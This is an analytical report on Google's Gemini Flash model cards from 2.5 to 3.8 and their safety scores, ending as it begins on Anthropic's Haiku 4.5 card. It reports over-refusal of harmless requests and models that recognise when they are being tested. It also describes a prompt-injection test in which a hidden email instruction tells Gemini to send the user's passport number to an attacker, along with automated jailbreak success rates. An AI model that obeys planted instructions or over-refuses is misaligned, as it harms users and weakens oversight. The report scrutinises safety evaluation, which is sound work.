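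Google said it publishes these reports once a model has left the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). This fits Gemini 2.0 Pro, which has no card in Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, and was released only as an experiment, according to a footnote there. The explanation does not account for 2.0 Flash, which had been a stable product since February. Google can also easily change the label. In its first card, it called the March version of 2.5 Pro a "Preview", and in the May edition it renamed the same version "Experimental".

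In August, British lawmakers wrote to Google DeepMind that they considered the delay a breach of the company's public commitments. They also criticised the card for lacking detail on external testing, and Google for refusing to confirm whether government agencies had taken part. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson replying that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

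### What the 2.5 Flash card reports

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 April 2025, and its report was still "coming soon" the next day, according to Gülen. The model became generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*. The 26 June edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) includes scores for both versions.

The scores come from automated tests that Google ran during development. The three safety tests check answers against Google's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Each safety score is the new model's violation rate minus that of 2.0 Flash, in percentage points, so a plus sign means more violations. A plus sign means an improvement in the other two rows, "tone", which measures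 how objective the model sounds when it refuses, and "instruction following", which measures how well it does what users ask while remaining safe.

| Change from Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percentage points | April preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Violations, image prompts | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone (higher is better) | +10.1 | +12.7 |
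| Instruction following (higher is better) | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Press coverage in May reported the preview's increases of 4.1 and 9.6 points, but the released version did worse than the preview on all three safety tests. Both columns use 2.0 Flash as the baseline, so the difference between them is the change from preview to release, if Google used the same prompts for both. By that calculation, the released model broke the rules on 4.6 more text prompts per 100 than the preview did, 3.3 more image prompts per 100, and 2 more multilingual prompts per 100.

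In its notes on the performance benchmarks, Google lists the previews of 17 April and 20 May but no later version. The column for general availability may therefore describe the May preview, so some customers may have had the worse version before June.

The table also implies that the released 2.5 Flash broke the rules on at least 8.7% of the text prompts and 12.9% of the image prompts, because 2.0 Flash's violation rate cannot have been below zero. The actual rates could be much higher.

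Google gives no prompt counts or error bars, so readers cannot calculate how likely the changes are to be due to chance. If 2.0 Flash had a violation rate near 10% and the two models' results were independent samples, an 8.7-point increase would exceed two standard errors, a common test for ruling out chance, with fewer than 150 prompts per model. A 1.55-point increase would need more than 3,000. Unless Google used very large test sets, the increases for text and images are therefore much stronger evidence of a real change than the one for multilingual safety.

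### Google's explanation

Google's main defence is that it trained 2.5 Flash to refuse less. In its technical report on the family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that the 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused many harmless requests. According to its model card, 2.0 Flash would sometimes refuse to answer the question "Do I sound Italian?"

The test results support this account. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash scored 13.2 points lower on instruction following and 2.5 Flash scored 13.6 points higher. A model that refuses many requests has fewer chances to break a content rule, so 2.0 Flash was hard to beat on violations.

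The preview's scores fit less well with a simple trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The April preview had already gained 30.1 of the eventual 33.5 points on instruction following, with less than half the eventual increase in text violations. Between the preview and the release, instruction following improved by 3.4 points while text violations rose by 4.6. Google does not explain why the smaller, later gain came with a larger rise in violations.

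Google also disputes how serious the violations were. It wrote that its staff had reviewed the flagged answers and found that they were "overwhelmingly" either false positives (acceptable answers the automated grader had wrongly flagged) or "not egregious". They mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. An automated grader could easily confuse a villain's bigoted speech in a novel with abuse aimed at a real person.

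However, Google does not say how many of the flagged answers were false positives and how many were real but milder violations. A model that answers more prompts gives the grader more text to misjudge, but false positives could account for the whole increase only if the grader made many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in five, for example, 2.5 Flash would have had to answer about 43 more of every 100 text prompts than 2.0 Flash to produce an 8.7-point increase. This isn't impossible, given how much instruction following improved, but a grader that inaccurate would also make Google's reported improvements less reliable. Google also does not define "egregious" or publish any of the disputed answers.

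Google describes manual review in almost the same words in the technical report and in the later model card for 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though Flash-Lite had different scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Google reviewed each model's answers separately.

Google's last argument relies on a second set of tests, which it calls assurance evaluations. Staff outside the model's development team run them, and Google hides the prompts from the developers so that they cannot train the model to pass. Google found that 2.5 Flash had "similar safety performance" to 2.0 Flash on these tests of content policies, including child safety. This is useful evidence because a development team can unintentionally tune a model to its own test set. But Google gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how large a difference would still count as "similar". The assurance tests may also include fewer of the creative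 requests on which 2.5 Flash did worse.

The 2.5 Flash model card lists only one known safety limitation, that the model sometimes sounds "preachy". Tone had improved by 12.7 points, but violations had risen on all three safety tests. A customer who read only the summary of limitations would have missed the increase in violations.

For dangerous capabilities, Google relied on its tests of the more capable 2.5 Pro and reported no separate frontier results for 2.5 Flash.

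### How the results vary between Google's own documents

The technical report compares Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Subtracting one set of results from the other gives a second estimate of the change from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash.

| Change from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, in percentage points | Model card, June | Implied by the technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts (English in the report) | +8.7 | +4.5 |
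| Violations, several languages | +1.55 | +8.9 |
| Violations, image prompts | +12.9 | +1.2 |
| Tone (higher is better) | +12.7 | +6.4 |
| Instruction following (higher is better) | +33.5 | +26.8 |

In both documents, 2.5 Flash has more violations than 2.0 Flash on all three tests, but the largest increase is for images in the card and for languages other than English in the technical report. Google warned in the technical report that it had recently updated the two text tests and that their results were not comparable with those in earlier reports or cards. It gave no such warning for the image test, where the two documents' estimates differ most.

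Google's cards for 2.5 Pro show how much revising a test can change a score when the model stays the same. Google compared the March version of 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro in both April and May. In the April card, violations were 3.6 points lower on text and 4.2 points lower on images. In the May card, they were 7.0 points lower on text and only 0.8 points lower on images, and the gain in instruction following shrank from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google said it had refined the automated grader and updated the prompts. The released 2.5 Flash's increases are larger than these shifts, but the shifts are a reason not to treat a figure like 12.9 as precise.

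The choice of baseline also affects the comparison between Flash and Pro. 2.5 Pro looks like an improvement in the May card and 2.5 Flash looks like a regression in June, but Google compared Pro with a model from two generations earlier and Flash with its direct predecessor. The technical report compares both with the 1.5 generation. On English text, 2.5 Flash had 8.2 points fewer violations than 1.5 Flash, though it did slightly worse in other languages and on images. 2.5 Pro had only 0.9 points fewer violations on English text.

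The technical report also gives absolute success rates for deliberate attacks on the models. Google had other Gemini models attack each model with prompts in ordinary language and use judges' scores to improve the attacks. The attackers obtained dangerous content, such as instructions for causing harm, in 38.3% of cases from 1.5 Flash, 25.2% from 2.0 Flash, 26.9% from 2.5 Flash and 24.3% from 2.5 Pro.

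The difference of 1.7 points between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash is small and could easily be chance, since the standard error would be about 2 points with 1,000 attacks on each model. The result supports part of Google's defence, because a test limited to dangerous content should show little change if 2.5 Flash's additional violations mostly involved sexual and hateful content. In the same exercise, the attackers found unhelpful answers in 6.6% of cases for 2.5 Flash and 8.1% for 2.0 Flash.

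2.5 Flash was much better than 2.0 Flash at resisting prompt injection. In Google's test, an attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions for Gemini to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Gemini processes the email when the user asks it to summarise recent messages. Google tried three automated methods of writing the instructions and counted how often the best attack from each succeeded across 500 scenarios.

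| Share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic: another model rewrites the instructions to make them more persuasive | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search: random text added to the instructions | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Tree of Attacks: creative approaches such as role play | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

Google attributed the improvement to new training against such attacks. It said 2.5 Pro was less resistant than 2.5 Flash because more capable models are harder to protect, but 2.5 Pro was less resistant to only two of the three attack methods. The attacks' success rates are still high for a model that can read and send email. Even so, a company choosing a model for that work had good reason to prefer 2.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, though a company running a public chatbot might have been more concerned about the increase in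 content violations. The prompt-injection results appear in the technical report but not in the 2.5 Flash model card.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), dated 22 July, covers a cheaper model for bulk work such as translation and classification. Developers can turn on or off its "thinking", the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google reported safety results for both settings, which it had not done for 2.5 Flash, although that model has the same option.

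| Change from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, in percentage points | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| Violations, several languages | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Violations, image prompts | −0.4 | −5.6 |
| Tone (higher is better) | +6.2 | +9.9 |
| Instruction following (higher is better) | +29.7 | +32.0 |

Flash-Lite regressed less than Flash on text safety and improved on image safety, while its instruction following improved nearly as much as Flash's. This weakens the argument that Google could not reduce refusals without a large increase in violations. The comparison is imperfect because the two model cards use different baselines, and 2.0 Flash-Lite may already have had more violations.

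Turning on thinking increased Flash-Lite's violations on text by 2.5 points and reduced them on images by 5.2. Developers might therefore turn thinking on when they use the model to classify photographs and off when they use it to write replies. Google does not explain the difference. In the technical report, it noted slightly more violations from both 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash when the thinking was visible, so some violations may occur in the reasoning and not in the final answer.

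The Flash-Lite card also contains a sign of lower factual reliability, though Google presents it as a performance score. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that OpenAI used for o4-mini, 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 10.7% correctly with thinking off and 13.0% with it on. Google compares these scores with 29.9% for 2.0 Flash. The model's predecessor, the preview of 2.0 Flash-Lite, scored 21.7%, but that figure appears only in the 2.0 Flash card. Google does not report how often 2.5 Flash-Lite answered wrongly and how often it declined to answer, so its hallucination rate is unknown.

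The next models in both lines had lower violation rates on text prompts. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a fall of 3.1 points from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* reports a fall of 1.18 points from 2.5 Flash-Lite to 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both falls are smaller than the largest increases in the 2025 cards, but because Google changed its tests, readers cannot tell how much of the earlier regression remained.

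## Gemini 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash: cards that refer to other cards

Between December 2025 and September 2026, Google released five Flash models in its Gemini 3 series (3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8) and two cheaper Flash-Lite models (3.1 and 3.5). Each has a model card with its own content-safety scores. But large parts of these cards just refer to earlier cards, and Google gives a full frontier safety assessment only for 3.7 Flash.

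The last three Flash models came out within about six weeks. Google announced 3.6 Flash on 21 July (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*), 3.7 Flash three weeks later (Google, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*), and 3.8 Flash on 2 September (Doshi and Popa, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*). It has since begun a new series, and describes Gemini 4 Hydrogen as its fast, efficient model for everyday coding and agents (Google, 2026, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*).

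### Tracing the safety policies

Google's content-safety scores count answers that break its policies, so readers need the policies to know what the scores measure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) has a one-sentence section on safety policies that refers to the card for 3.7 Flash. In the same section, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers to the card for 3.6 Flash, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) refers to the card for 3.5 Flash, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers to the card for 3 Flash. The 3 Flash card refers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the flagship of November 2025.

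Google DeepMind does not list the policies until the sixth document in the chain, the 3 Pro card. They cover the same six subjects as the policies in the 2.5 Flash card. The list is about 50 words long, so Google could easily have reprinted it in each card.

References to earlier documents keep a card short, make new material easier to find, and avoid slightly different copies of the same policy. They work less well when the earlier document changes or no longer fits the new model.

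Google warns that it may update its cards, and it changed the one for 3.7 Flash after the launch. In an early version, Google DeepMind described the model as having improved core reasoning. A later version adds a mention of support for "agentic video understanding" but has no list of changes. A reference to another card may therefore lead to different text from one month to the next.

References to older cards can leave a description of training data out of date. Google gives 3.6 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, the date of its latest training data. The 3.6 card refers to 3.5 Flash for a description of that data, and the chain again ends at the 3 Pro card, which Google published in November 2025 for a model with a cutoff of January 2025. The card's broad categories, such as web documents, licensed data and user data, may still be right, but it could not have described data from 2026.

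Google named jailbreaks and possible degradation over long conversations as the two main risks for Gemini 3 Pro, but the warning about long conversations is hard to find from the newest Flash cards. The risk sections in the 3.5 and 3.6 Flash cards refer to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which refers to the 3 Pro card. The 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards have no risk section. They list jailbreaks among the models' limitations, but a business building a chatbot with 3.8 Flash would find the warning about long conversations only by following references on another subject and then reading on.

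The cards also contain small mistakes, probably from copying. The sentence on acceptable use in the 3.8 card still refers to 3.7 Flash. A footnote in both the 3.7 and 3.8 cards describes the tone score as a comparison with 3 Flash, but the table heading names each model's immediate predecessor.

Google DeepMind's (2026) card for the robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2 also refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card for known limitations, and that card refers them to the 3 Flash card. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers "the Gemini 3 Pro family of models" in one entry and describes every later model as "based on" 3 Pro. The Flash cards also use "based on" without explaining whether it means further training, distillation or something else.

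### The content-safety scores

Google did run new content-safety tests on every Flash model. The results are again given as the change in percentage points from the previous model. In every column except tone, a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Compared with | Violations, text | Violations, several languages | Violations, images | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
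| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

The largest regression is in the last row. On multilingual prompts, 3.8 Flash broke Google's rules at a rate 5.4 percentage points higher than 3.7 Flash did, so its violation rate was at least 5.4%. On the published figures, this increase cancels 99% of the 5.45-point improvement Google reported for 3.6 Flash in July.

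Google described these two changes differently, writing that 3.6 Flash "outperforms" 3.5 Flash on multilingual safety but that 3.8 Flash had "regressed slightly" in languages other than English. It did mention the regression in the text above the table, which it had not done for the larger increases in the 2.5 Flash card.

Google does not publish the number of prompts, but chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test was small. If 3.7 Flash had a violation rate near 10%, a 5.4-point increase would exceed two standard errors with about 300 prompts per model. The 1.17-point increase in text violations for 3.7 Flash would need about 5,500 prompts per model to exceed the same threshold.

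Google also does not say which languages got worse, what kind of content was involved or why the regression happened. It repeats its 2025 explanation about false positives and mild violations. The same sentence appears in every card in the series, including the one for 3.5 Flash, where violations did not rise on any of the three tests. Google's specialist red teamers, who work outside the development team, found "similar or improved" content safety in 3.8 Flash. Their result could be consistent with the regression if they worked mostly in English or the additional violations were mild, but Google does not give enough detail to check either.

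3.8 Flash, the model with the regression, was also available to more people than 3.7 Flash. Google had offered 3.7 Flash to individuals through Spark, an agent in the Gemini app for paying subscribers. It released 3.8 Flash more generally in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine.

### Why the changes cannot be added up

Google warns in every card that the results are not comparable with earlier ones, so adding up the changes does not reliably show how 3.8 Flash compares with 2.5 Flash. The five multilingual changes total −3.03 points and the five text changes −7.58, which would make 3.8 Flash safer on both tests if the results were comparable.

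Suppose r₁ stands for violation rates on August's version of a test and r₂ for rates on September's. The sum of the last two changes is then:

[r₁(3.7) − r₁(3.6)] + [r₂(3.8) − r₂(3.7)]

Adding the two published changes gives the difference between 3.6 and 3.8 Flash only if 3.7 Flash did equally well on both versions of the prompt set. If 3.7 Flash broke the rules on 6% of the August prompts and 9% of a harder September set, Google could still have published changes of −0.48 and +5.4, but their sum of +4.92 would not be the difference between 3.6 and 3.8 Flash on either set. Comparing the September increase with the July improvement has the same problem, so the 99% figure above compares two published numbers and does not show that 3.8 Flash is back at the level of 3.5 Flash.

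The error could be large. When Google revised its tests in spring 2025, the text score for an unchanged version of 2.5 Pro moved by 3.4 points against the same baseline. A single shift of that size would cancel the entire apparent multilingual gain since 2.5 Flash. But Google uses the same warning every time, and may have changed its tests little in the three weeks between 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. Google could resolve this by running all the models on one fixed set of prompts and publishing the rates.

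The direction of each change is more reliable than the total, because each card compares two models on what should be the same test. Unjustified refusals rose slightly in each of the last four releases, though Google called them "low" every time. The image score did not change in any of those releases. Perhaps neither model in each comparison broke the rules on any image prompt, in which case the test had become too easy to reveal a regression.

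### Flash-Lite: fewer violations and more refusals

Google released 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026 and 3.5 Flash-Lite in July. The scores below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026).

| Change in percentage points | 3.1 Flash-Lite against 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite against 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −1.18 | −8.14 |
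| Violations, several languages | −1.84 | −0.92 |
| Violations, images | −21.7 | 0 |
| Tone (higher is better) | +14.59 | +3.04 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | −14.41 | +5.32 |

The image score for 3.1 Flash-Lite implies that the older model, 2.5 Flash-Lite, broke the rules on at least 21.7% of the image prompts in this test. Readers of the older model's card would not have expected such a high rate, because Google reported an improvement in image safety there too. Since both scores are relative, customers could learn of the problem only once Google compared the old model with a better one, and even then they had to infer it themselves.

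3.1 Flash-Lite reduced both violations and unjustified refusals, while 3.5 Flash-Lite reduced violations but refused more often. Google called the increase in refusals "slight" and said the model is more likely to decline sensitive topics to remain safe.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what people ask. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and 5,000 are harmless but borderline, and the model behaves as it did in Google's tests. The change would prevent about 81 violations and cause about 266 more refusals. The operator of a public chatbot might accept that, but a company using Flash-Lite to sort abusive messages might not, because its harmless requests contain a lot of abusive text and every refusal leaves a message unsorted.

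### How Google clears a model without a full assessment

For dangerous capabilities, Google usually relies on a carried-over assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Google tested a reference model and found it below the Critical Capability Level in some domain, such as cyberattacks.
2. The new model is no more capable than the reference model in that domain.
3. Therefore the new model is also below the level.

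The conclusion follows if both claims are true. The claim that the new model is no more capable is harder to establish, because Google makes it without running the full tests on that model.

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a tested model needs a full assessment only if its capabilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To decide, Google considers factors such as the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and it may run a lighter set of its dangerous-capability tests.

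The Framework also requires Google to compare a later version with the last one that had a full assessment. Otherwise, a series of improvements, each too small to require testing, could take a model past a threshold unnoticed. Google followed this rule in its cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash by comparing both models with the fully assessed 3.1 Pro rather than the previous Flash model. The chain of references is therefore much shorter for dangerous capabilities than for safety policies.

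Google stated the argument most simply for 3 Flash, writing that the model was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", which was below every Critical Capability Level. Scores in Google's later cards are mixed but broadly support this. 3 Flash scored lower than 3 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (33.7% to 37.5%), but higher on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming (49.6% to 43.3%).

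The argument was stronger for 3.1 Flash-Lite. It scored 16.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 44.4% for 3.1 Pro, and was also behind on the other tests that appear in both cards. 3.5 Flash-Lite was closer to 3.1 Pro. The two tied at 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, but 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 54.0% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, against 73.8% for 3.1 Pro.

### The assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro

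The cards for 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and both Flash-Lite models rely on the assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026). Google found 3.1 Pro below the alert thresholds for harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as 3 Pro had, and Google ran extra tests before concluding that it was below the Critical Capability Level.

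Google ran most of these tests in Deep Think mode, a setting for more complex problems. This makes the result a better reference for smaller models, since it is closer to the most 3.1 Pro could do. Cyberattacks were an exception, because the model did considerably worse at them with Deep Think than without it once Google took the cost of computation into account.

Google calls its approach a "safety buffer". If a model is below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the Critical Capability Level. Google could not use this reasoning for cyberattacks, because the series had already passed the alert threshold.

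Google reported AI research scores from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks scaled against human performance. 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for 3 Pro. On one task, it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Google had described 3 Pro as "substantially below" the alert threshold but wrote only that 3.1 Pro "remains beneath" it. Google does not publish the threshold, so readers cannot calculate how much more later models could improve before reaching it.

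In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi called the Gemini 3.1 Pro card "thin" because it gave only a quick summary of the frontier tests. For more detail, Google refers readers to its report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it published three months earlier.

### Whether the argument held for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash

3.1 Pro stayed the reference model for months because its replacement was late. Google still had not released its next flagship, 3.5 Pro, when it launched 3.6 Flash, according to *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* (Constantin, 2026). In the July card, Google justified using 3.1 Pro by saying it was the "most generally capable model" at the time. The benchmark table in the same card suggests that this claim needs qualifying.

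| Test | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSWE (longer programming tasks) | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.4% | 40.2% | not given |
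| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1% | 72.1% | not given |

In the 3.5 Flash card, Google listed 13 scores for both 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and 3.5 Flash was ahead on ten. In the July card for 3.6 Flash, 3.6 Flash was ahead of 3.1 Pro on all ten scores listed for both. But Google chose the tests, and its July table leaves out Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, two of the three on which 3.5 Flash had done worse. The tables show that 3.6 Flash was much better than 3.1 Pro at programming and machine-learning engineering, but they don't establish that it was more capable in general.

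Google wrote that both Flash models excel "at agents and coding" but have no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the domains its Framework covers. It also ran additional cyber tests on each model and found both below the Critical Capability Level.

This reply is reasonable for biological and chemical weapons, because a model can become much better at fixing software without learning more about growing a pathogen. But neither card has a biology benchmark that compares the new model with 3.1 Pro, so readers have to trust Google on this point.

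Better programming ability is an obvious reason for concern about cyberattacks. Google had direct evidence on this risk from additional tests but published no scores from them, though it had reported how many challenges 3 Pro solved. It mentions no additional cyber tests for 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is part of the same series.

The reply is weakest for AI research. 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, 21.3 points above 3.1 Pro's 42.6%. MLE-Bench measures skill at building machine-learning systems, which is part of the work that the Framework's research thresholds cover, so the gain seems to be a material increase in that domain.

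This doesn't mean that 3.6 Flash was near a Critical Capability Level. Under version 3.1, a model reaches one of the two levels for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It reaches the other if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Entering data-science competitions is much easier than either. Google could have acknowledged the rise in performance and argued that it did not undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, which is the Framework's other condition. That case would have been stronger than denying a material increase, especially with a RE-Bench score for 3.6 Flash to support it.

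Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google adopted them on 17 April 2026, without the press release that had come with each earlier version, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two months earlier, so that assessment did not use these levels. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash came out after the change, but in their cards Google ruled out only the Critical Capability Levels.

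### What the argument cannot cover

An assessment carried over from an earlier model cannot cover refusals, because they depend so heavily on safety training. Google found no material increase in the relevant capabilities from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, yet multilingual violations rose by 5.4 points. Google tested each new model for content violations rather than infer its refusals from an earlier one. If it had also carried over the content-safety results from 3.7 Flash, customers would not have known about the regression.

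The Flash cards have no similar results for alignment and agentic behaviour, such as how often a model damages files, ignores restrictions, falsely reports success or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Google had published success rates for attacks using hidden instructions in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5. These tests matter more for the newer models, since Google advertises Spark, which ran on 3.7 Flash, as an agent that "runs 24/7, taking action on your behalf".

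The Framework does little to fill this gap. Its section on misalignment starts with a model's ability to understand its situation and get around oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google commits to regularly assessing the resulting risk only after a model reaches the Tracked Capability Level, and those assessments may consider how the model tends to behave.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash gets its own assessment

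In August, Google assessed 3.7 Flash directly under version 3.1 of the Framework. It did not explain why this update needed a full assessment when the previous two Flash models had not. At its introductory price, 3.7 Flash cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $12 for 3.1 Pro, the flagship that had served as the reference.

| Domain | 3.1 Pro, February | 3.7 Flash, August |
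|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
| Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached | Alert threshold reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold |
| AI research | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Below alert threshold | Tracked Capability Level not reached |

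3.7 Flash did not reach a Critical Capability Level in any domain, but it passed an alert threshold for weapons that the larger 3.1 Pro had stayed below six months earlier.

Google based the weapons result mainly on red-teaming by experts, who found that the model gave a modest advantage over searching the web. Some experts obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of a harmful plan in both scenarios Google tested, so Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold. It decided that the model was still below the Critical Capability Level because the average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

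This reasoning fits the definition of the level, which covers help for people with low to medium resources. Someone who doesn't know what is missing from an answer will struggle to ask for it. But the conclusion is weaker if one expert can write prompts that others reuse, and Google does not say whether it tested for that.

Another part of the table seems to conflict with the red-teaming result. When Google ruled out the lower Tracked Capability Level, it wrote that the model lacks the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete the most important harm scenarios. Yet some experts had obtained usable information covering both tested scenarios in full. The two statements are compatible if Google means that the model could not complete the scenarios without expert guidance, or if it used different scenarios for the two levels, but Google does not explain which in the card.

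For cyberattacks, Google reported only that 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. On AI research, it found that the model could complete individual programming tasks but could not combine them into a whole research project without human help.

Google found that 3.7 Flash understood its situation better than 3.1 Pro did and was "observant enough" to recognise correctly when it was in a test, though it could not get round the test's restrictions. Google does not say whether 3.7 Flash also recognised the content-safety tests or, if it did, whether it behaved differently in them.

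The August results also help readers judge Google's earlier decision on 3.6 Flash. Google built 3.7 Flash from 3.6 Flash, and the newer model scored higher on most of the published benchmarks, including all those in biology. Since 3.7 Flash was below every Critical Capability Level, 3.6 Flash very probably was too. This is better evidence than the comparison with 3.1 Pro, because 3.7 Flash, the tested model, is more capable than 3.6 Flash.

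The same results cast doubt on Google's claim that 3.6 Flash was no more capable than 3.1 Pro in the relevant domains. 3.7 Flash came three weeks later and passed the alert threshold for weapons, but its gains over 3.6 Flash on biology tests were moderate, such as 82.1% against 76.1% on LABBench2, a set of research tasks. Those gains may have been enough to take 3.7 Flash past the threshold. 3.6 Flash may also have been close to the threshold or already past it, or Google may have changed how it tests. Google has not published weapons results for 3.6 Flash that would distinguish these explanations.

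Google published the table at launch and a longer report afterwards. Google promised in the early version of the card that the Gemini 3.7 Frontier Safety Framework Report would appear "shortly", and the later version links to it. Such separate reports had been rare. After the Framework's April update, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed one only for Gemini 3 Pro, though Google had fully assessed 3.1 Pro in February.

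### Gemini 3.8 Flash relies on 3.7 Flash

For 3.8 Flash in September, Google went back to relying on an earlier model's assessment. It found no meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains over 3.7 Flash in the Framework's domains, and concluded that the new model was "unlikely" to reach any Tracked or Critical Capability Level.

In some ways this was a better comparison than the one for 3.6 Flash. The reference model was the new model's direct predecessor, and its assessment had included the Tracked Capability Levels. It was also only about three weeks old, which left less time for a large change in ability.

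But 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both weapons and cyberattacks, so under Google's own approach there was no longer a safety buffer in either domain. In May and July, Google had responded to the cyber alert by running additional tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. The 3.8 card refers only to "our assessments" and does not mention additional tests for cyberattacks or weapons. Google also advertised 3.8 Flash as better at software engineering and released it with a specialised cybersecurity version, 3.8 Flash Cyber.

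## Claude Haiku: from a shared card to a system card of its own

When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025, it published a 39-page system card for that model alone. The card gives most of Haiku's results as absolute rates, next to those of the previous Haiku and of larger models, whereas Google's cards for its Flash models give content-safety results only as changes from an earlier model.

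Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes, from Haiku, the smallest, through Sonnet to Opus, the largest. At first, Haiku models shared a card with larger models. In March 2024 Anthropic described Claude 3 Haiku in one model card with Sonnet and Opus, and that October it covered Claude 3.5 Haiku in an addendum shared with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new Haiku can be more capable than an old flagship. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, Claude 3.5 Haiku surpassed Claude 3 Opus on many benchmarks.

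### Harmful requests and harmless ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 gives these results for single questions.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered safely | 99.38% | 99.72% | 99.29% | 98.76% |
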